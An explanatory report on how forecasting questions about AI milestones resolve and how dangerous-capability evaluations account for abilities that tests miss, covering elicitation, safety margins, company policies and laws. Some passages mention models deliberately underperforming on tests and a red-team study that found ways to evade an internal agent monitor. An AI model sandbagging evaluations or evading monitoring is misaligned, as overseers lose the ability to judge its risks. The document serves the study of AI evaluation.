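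The Riemann hypothesis shows how much a question's resolution date can depend on the evidence it requires. A question about the announcement of a proof would have resolved on 20 November, and one that required an independent check on 21 November. One that required coverage by a major news outlet would have resolved by 23 November, when Euronews published *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). But a question about the million-dollar prize is still open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the prize rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. A question about AI working alone would need a ruling, since Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion.

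The source of a score can matter as much as the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that in February 2026 Epoch improved the scaffold and raised the token limits in its version of the benchmark, which raised models' scores significantly. A forecasting question that used Epoch's figures could have resolved on the day of the change without any new model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has stricter conditions than most. The system must be commercially available and outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The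 median date for superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, was 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50% of 80%, or 40%. Under the same condition, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2065 at 75%, which makes the overall chance 75% of 80%, or 60%. If the overall chance grows steadily between those dates, it passes 50% in about 2057.

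Questions about what a panel will agree on can also confuse readers. In another part of the same project, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then changed the report to match the question after criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because someone could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

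Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a much earlier date for a less demanding achievement, with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

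"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and in the worked example above, the chance of exhibition rises from 30% to 60% during that year. Legg's definition also doesn't specify how reliably the agent must succeed, what it may cost or who would decide, so two people could look at the same system at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether he was right.

Some of the gap between Legg's date and the panel's comes from these differences in wording. A typical person is a lower standard than the top tenth of every profession, and a system will exist for a while before it is sold at an acceptable price and half of a panel agrees that it qualifies. But the wording can't explain a gap of 20 years or more. Respondents to the AI Futures Project survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which is at least as high a standard as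 the panel's. They seem to expect much faster progress than the panel does.

Surveys could separate such disagreements from differences in wording by asking the same people for three dates: when a well-funded team could first get a model to show an ability, when a team will do so, and when outsiders will see it. Only the last is easy to check. To make the first checkable, a survey could specify an attempt, such as a named team spending six months and $1 million on eliciting the ability from any model available at the start of 2028. If a sponsor paid for the attempt, the result would settle the question for that budget. If nobody paid, the organisers could cancel the question instead of counting the lack of a demonstration as a failure.

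## How should evaluation rules allow for abilities that tests missed?

A company has to decide whether to release a finished model even when it is uncertain what the model can do. Companies usually define a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A model that fails the tests may still have the ability, because test results give only a lower bound. Evaluation rules can allow for this by requiring better attempts to elicit the ability before anyone accepts the result, adding a safety margin to the score, repeating the tests later, and making testers report their budgets and methods.

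### Better elicitation before the verdict

Testers can't try every scaffold, so they have to judge which failures more work would fix. METR (2024) proposed guidelines for sorting failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the attempt as a success |
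| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on practice tasks, then accepts any failures in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or fixes it on practice tasks and accepts the failures that remain |

The final test uses separate tasks because an improvement might work only on the tasks the team practised on. A spurious failure is one that keeps recurring in the same form and that an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and 15 of its failures are spurious, the tester could record 55 successes. This may be too generous, since some of those 15 attempts might have failed later for another reason.

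METR also lists warning signs. If a model's scores on the same task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, the task may be ambiguous or the scaffold may be crashing. If removing faulty runs lowers the overall score, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test. A developer who wants a low score has a reason to classify spurious failures as real, so METR suggests that an outsider read the transcripts. The testers finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and another team can check this by trying to improve it. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations reasoned guesses.

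The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a checklist for running elicitation more like laboratory work. Researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They report both the methods that helped and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also consider who might misuse the model, since a lone criminal may lack the expertise to judge its answers or the computing power to run many copies. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A tester could therefore follow the whole checklist and still miss a scaffold that would have worked.

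### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for abilities that elicitation missed and for improvements that people make after the test. METR (2024) includes improvements by outsiders who steal the model's weights (its parameters), because they can keep working on their copy.

METR (2024) also published an example protocol that turns test results into a single score, adjusts it, and compares it with a threshold. The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and tasks at each further level take four times as long. L is the sum of the success rates at all levels, and the time horizon in hours is

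H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and on none of the longer tasks. L, the sum of these success rates, is then 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the 50% and 10% rates to 80% and 30%, L would grow by 0.5 and the horizon would double.

Suppose a company has measured this 1.7-hour horizon and its threshold is 8 hours. It expects better scaffolds to double the horizon, and methods discovered in the six months before the next test to add another 50%. The margin is a factor of 3, so the adjusted horizon is 5.1 hours and the model passes.

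But the company can't be sure of that factor. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that the true factor is 1.5, a 40% chance that it is 3, and 20% that it is 6. Only a factor of 6 would take the model past the threshold.

| Margin | Adjusted horizon | Decision | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 hours | Release with ordinary safeguards | 20% chance that people can get the model past the threshold |
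| 6 | 10.3 hours | Add stronger safeguards first | 80% chance that the safeguards were unnecessary |

Suppose the stronger safeguards cost $50 million, including the delay, and work perfectly. Without them, releasing a model that can pass the threshold carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, or $1 billion in expected damage. The small margin has an expected cost of $200 million (20% of $1 billion), while the large one costs $50 million. If the expected damage were below $250 million, the small margin would be cheaper.

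The choice between a margin of 1.5 and a margin of 6 matters only for scores between 1 hour 20 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. Below that range, multiplying the score by 6 still gives less than 8 hours, and above it, multiplying by 1.5 gives more than 8 hours. A margin of 10 would also hold back a model with a one-hour horizon, at a cost of $50 million, although that model could reach six hours at most.

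Nobody has good estimates of these factors. Eli Lifland and Joel Becker tried to forecast them for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. Davidson and colleagues had measured each enhancement by the extra training compute that would give the same improvement. Lifland and Becker extended this work to estimate how quickly such gains grow over time, but they obtained only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient.

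Nobody knows how well enhancements combine. Two enhancements that are each worth five times as much training compute might together be worth 25 times as much, or only five times if both fix the same weakness. Lifland and Becker recommend testing how enhancements combine, and measuring their effects on tasks that resemble the dangerous abilities instead of on average benchmark scores.

METR's protocol has a separate rule for random variation. If the 95% confidence interval for a model's score includes the threshold, the testers must either rerun the tasks until the interval falls below it or treat the model as having crossed it. They must also correct for stopping early, because each time they check the results, the interval could be below the threshold by chance. This rule can't replace a margin for missed abilities, because repeating a test with a poor scaffold doesn't correct for the abilities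 that the scaffold fails to bring out.

In 2024, METR judged, as a very conservative limit, that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Evaluators can no longer use that limit to clear leading models. METR's recent estimates of these models' horizons are above ten hours, although it now calculates horizons differently.

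### Testing again

Repeating the tests can reveal abilities that people have learned to elicit since the last round. Testing more often also permits a smaller margin, because less can change between rounds. In the example, testing every three months instead of every six would reduce the allowance for new methods from 1.5 to about 1.2, and the adjusted horizon from 5.1 hours to 4.2.

However, frequent testing can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months but switched to every six in October 2024, because the shorter interval had forced teams to run evaluations instead of improving them. In its public log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the company thought the delay had improved the elicitation.

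Retesting also helps little after a company publishes a model's weights, since people who have downloaded them can keep using the model whatever a later test finds. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

### Reporting budgets and methods

Readers can judge a failed test better if they know the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools, any fine-tuning, and whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. METR's protocol requires a compute budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour a task needs, so if a task would take $500 of an expert's time, the budget must be at least $1,000. In its guidelines, METR also asks testers to explain every attempt that fell short of the best score.

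With these details, a reader can estimate how likely the testers were to find an ability if the model had it, and another team can try methods the testers left out. But reporting a weak test doesn't improve it, and full disclosure can be dangerous. For example, a scaffold that is good at finding software flaws would also help attackers, so companies have a legitimate reason, as well as a commercial one, to withhold some methods.

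### What the companies have promised

The current company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of them gives a number for the safety margin.

| Company | Elicitation | Margin | Repeat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No required method or amount of effort | None specified | A risk report every three to six months, with extra reports on some more dangerous models |
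| OpenAI | "State-of-the-art" evaluations, with one-time results treated as lower bounds | "Appropriate" | Possible at any stage, with no fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" scaffolds, inference compute and other aids | Alert thresholds meant to give early warning, with no stated size | Before a new model's first external release, and again for later versions with important new abilities |

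Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a buffer that would let training compute grow sixfold before a model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further research would affect results. It explained that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer.

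Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully met the old rules. Some evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the resulting risk to be minimal. The figures in the old rules had been hard to justify, but outsiders could use them to see when the company fell short.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, the company said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The new risk reports must include evaluations of each model they cover, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun old tests with newer elicitation methods. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public, it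 must publish an extra analysis within 30 days.

OpenAI has partly compensated for the missing number by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports one such decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased.

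OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a model could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework also allows OpenAI to replace a measured score with a conservative upper bound where a model may be deliberately underperforming. If OpenAI applied both rules strictly, an inconclusive test could stop a project.

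Google DeepMind accepts that attackers may put more effort into elicitation than its own testers, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than its own staff to use its models for this. It can therefore also look at how much its models speed up its own work.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind repeats an assessment mainly when there is a more capable version of the model. A better scaffold that an outsider invents for a version already on sale would not meet that condition. The company says it learns from monitoring after release and may test more often if its safety buffer looks too small, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

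### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign it to have less paperwork and more legal certainty under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that relies on a less advanced test therefore has to show that it was enough.

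Companies that sign the Code must also define measurable risk tiers in advance, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. This makes it harder to move a threshold after seeing a score. METR (2025) drew on the Code and on California's law to write a template for company frameworks. Under the template, a company chooses when during development to run lighter and full evaluations, uses state-of-the-art elicitation and adds "appropriate safety margins". The template again does not specify the size of the margins.

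American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before deploying a model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators, according to TensorFeed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

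Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The main provisions of these three laws do not set a minimum for elicitation, a margin size or an interval between capability tests. A company could probably comply with them by publishing and following a framework that required little testing. Incident reports reveal a missed ability only after it has contributed to an incident.

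### Outside reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

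Embedded evaluators could reduce several weaknesses in company testing. They may be able to see which scaffolds employees use, read transcripts of failed runs and notice abilities in everyday work that no formal test covers. METR had already shown the value of such access when two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found several ways to avoid the monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

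Anthropic selects its own reviewers, so a reviewer that hopes to be chosen again may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. To reduce this risk, the policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and advises against using groups that depend entirely on work for AI companies. The EU Code is firmer about outside evaluation. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that signatories must use independent evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or can show that their model is as safe as one that already complies.

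### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that failed tests justify confidence in a model's safety only if several assumptions hold:

- The testers have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that can't do the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers have brought out enough of the model's ability.

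The assumption about test tasks can fail even when the testing is thorough. Suppose testers measure whether a model can break into a network by exploiting software flaws. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to share a password.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Testers have to find precursors, which are easier abilities that must appear before the dangerous one. The gap in training compute between the two must be large enough for someone to notice the precursor and stop training. If one underlying improvement produces both abilities together, the precursor gives no warning. Testers also have to track everything that makes models better, including new algorithms and data, and forecast the effects of these improvements accurately.

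Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption about elicitation may be justifiable for human misuse, because testers can have advantages the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and versions of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might use methods no tester knows about or underperform on purpose. They propose that regulators make developers publish and defend their assumptions. Outside experts would review the defence, and development of high-risk systems would stop if the defence was inadequate.

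A failed test can't prove an ability absent under all future conditions, but it can support the narrower claim that people with less skill and access than the testers could not produce the ability with current methods. To keep such a claim up to date, Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and keep applying new elicitation methods to a fixed setup that conservatively approximates real use. It doubts that any developer could match the whole machine learning research community at elicitation, so the claim is weakest for models with published weights, which anyone can work on.

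Evaluators could also test their margins, as METR suggests, by checking whether later teams exceeded the predicted ability. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that there will be enough generations of models to build a track record, and a convincing one would require many. If a margin held for 20 past models, and those cases were independent and representative, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 models without a failure.

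### The cost of caution

Barnett and Thiergart say that many of their assumptions can't currently be justified, so if regulators applied the proposal strictly, it would stop development of high-risk systems for an unknown time. Users would lose the benefits of those systems, including help for defenders in finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument serves the interests of a company that wants to continue, and it doesn't apply to a rule that binds every developer.

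METR recommends setting cautious thresholds and, when a test result crosses one, often pausing first to run better tests, which cost much less than permanent safeguards. It designed its protocol to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. A company under commercial pressure may design the new tests to get the answer it wants, so METR asks for independent experts to examine them.

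In the worked example, suppose another $3 million of elicitation has a 90% chance of taking the model past 8 hours if that is possible at all. The company adds the $50 million safeguards only if the elicitation succeeds. The chance of this is 18% (90% of 20%), so the safeguards cost $9 million on average. The company also has a 2% chance of missing the ability and releasing the model without safeguards, which adds $20 million in expected damage. Including the elicitation, the expected total is $32 million, compared with $50 million for adding the safeguards immediately and $200 million for releasing the model on the original score.

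This result depends on the chance of a disaster. If a release above the threshold carried a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster instead of 1%, the cost of missing the ability would rise to $40 million and the total to $52 million. Adding the safeguards immediately would then be slightly cheaper, even though they would probably be unnecessary.
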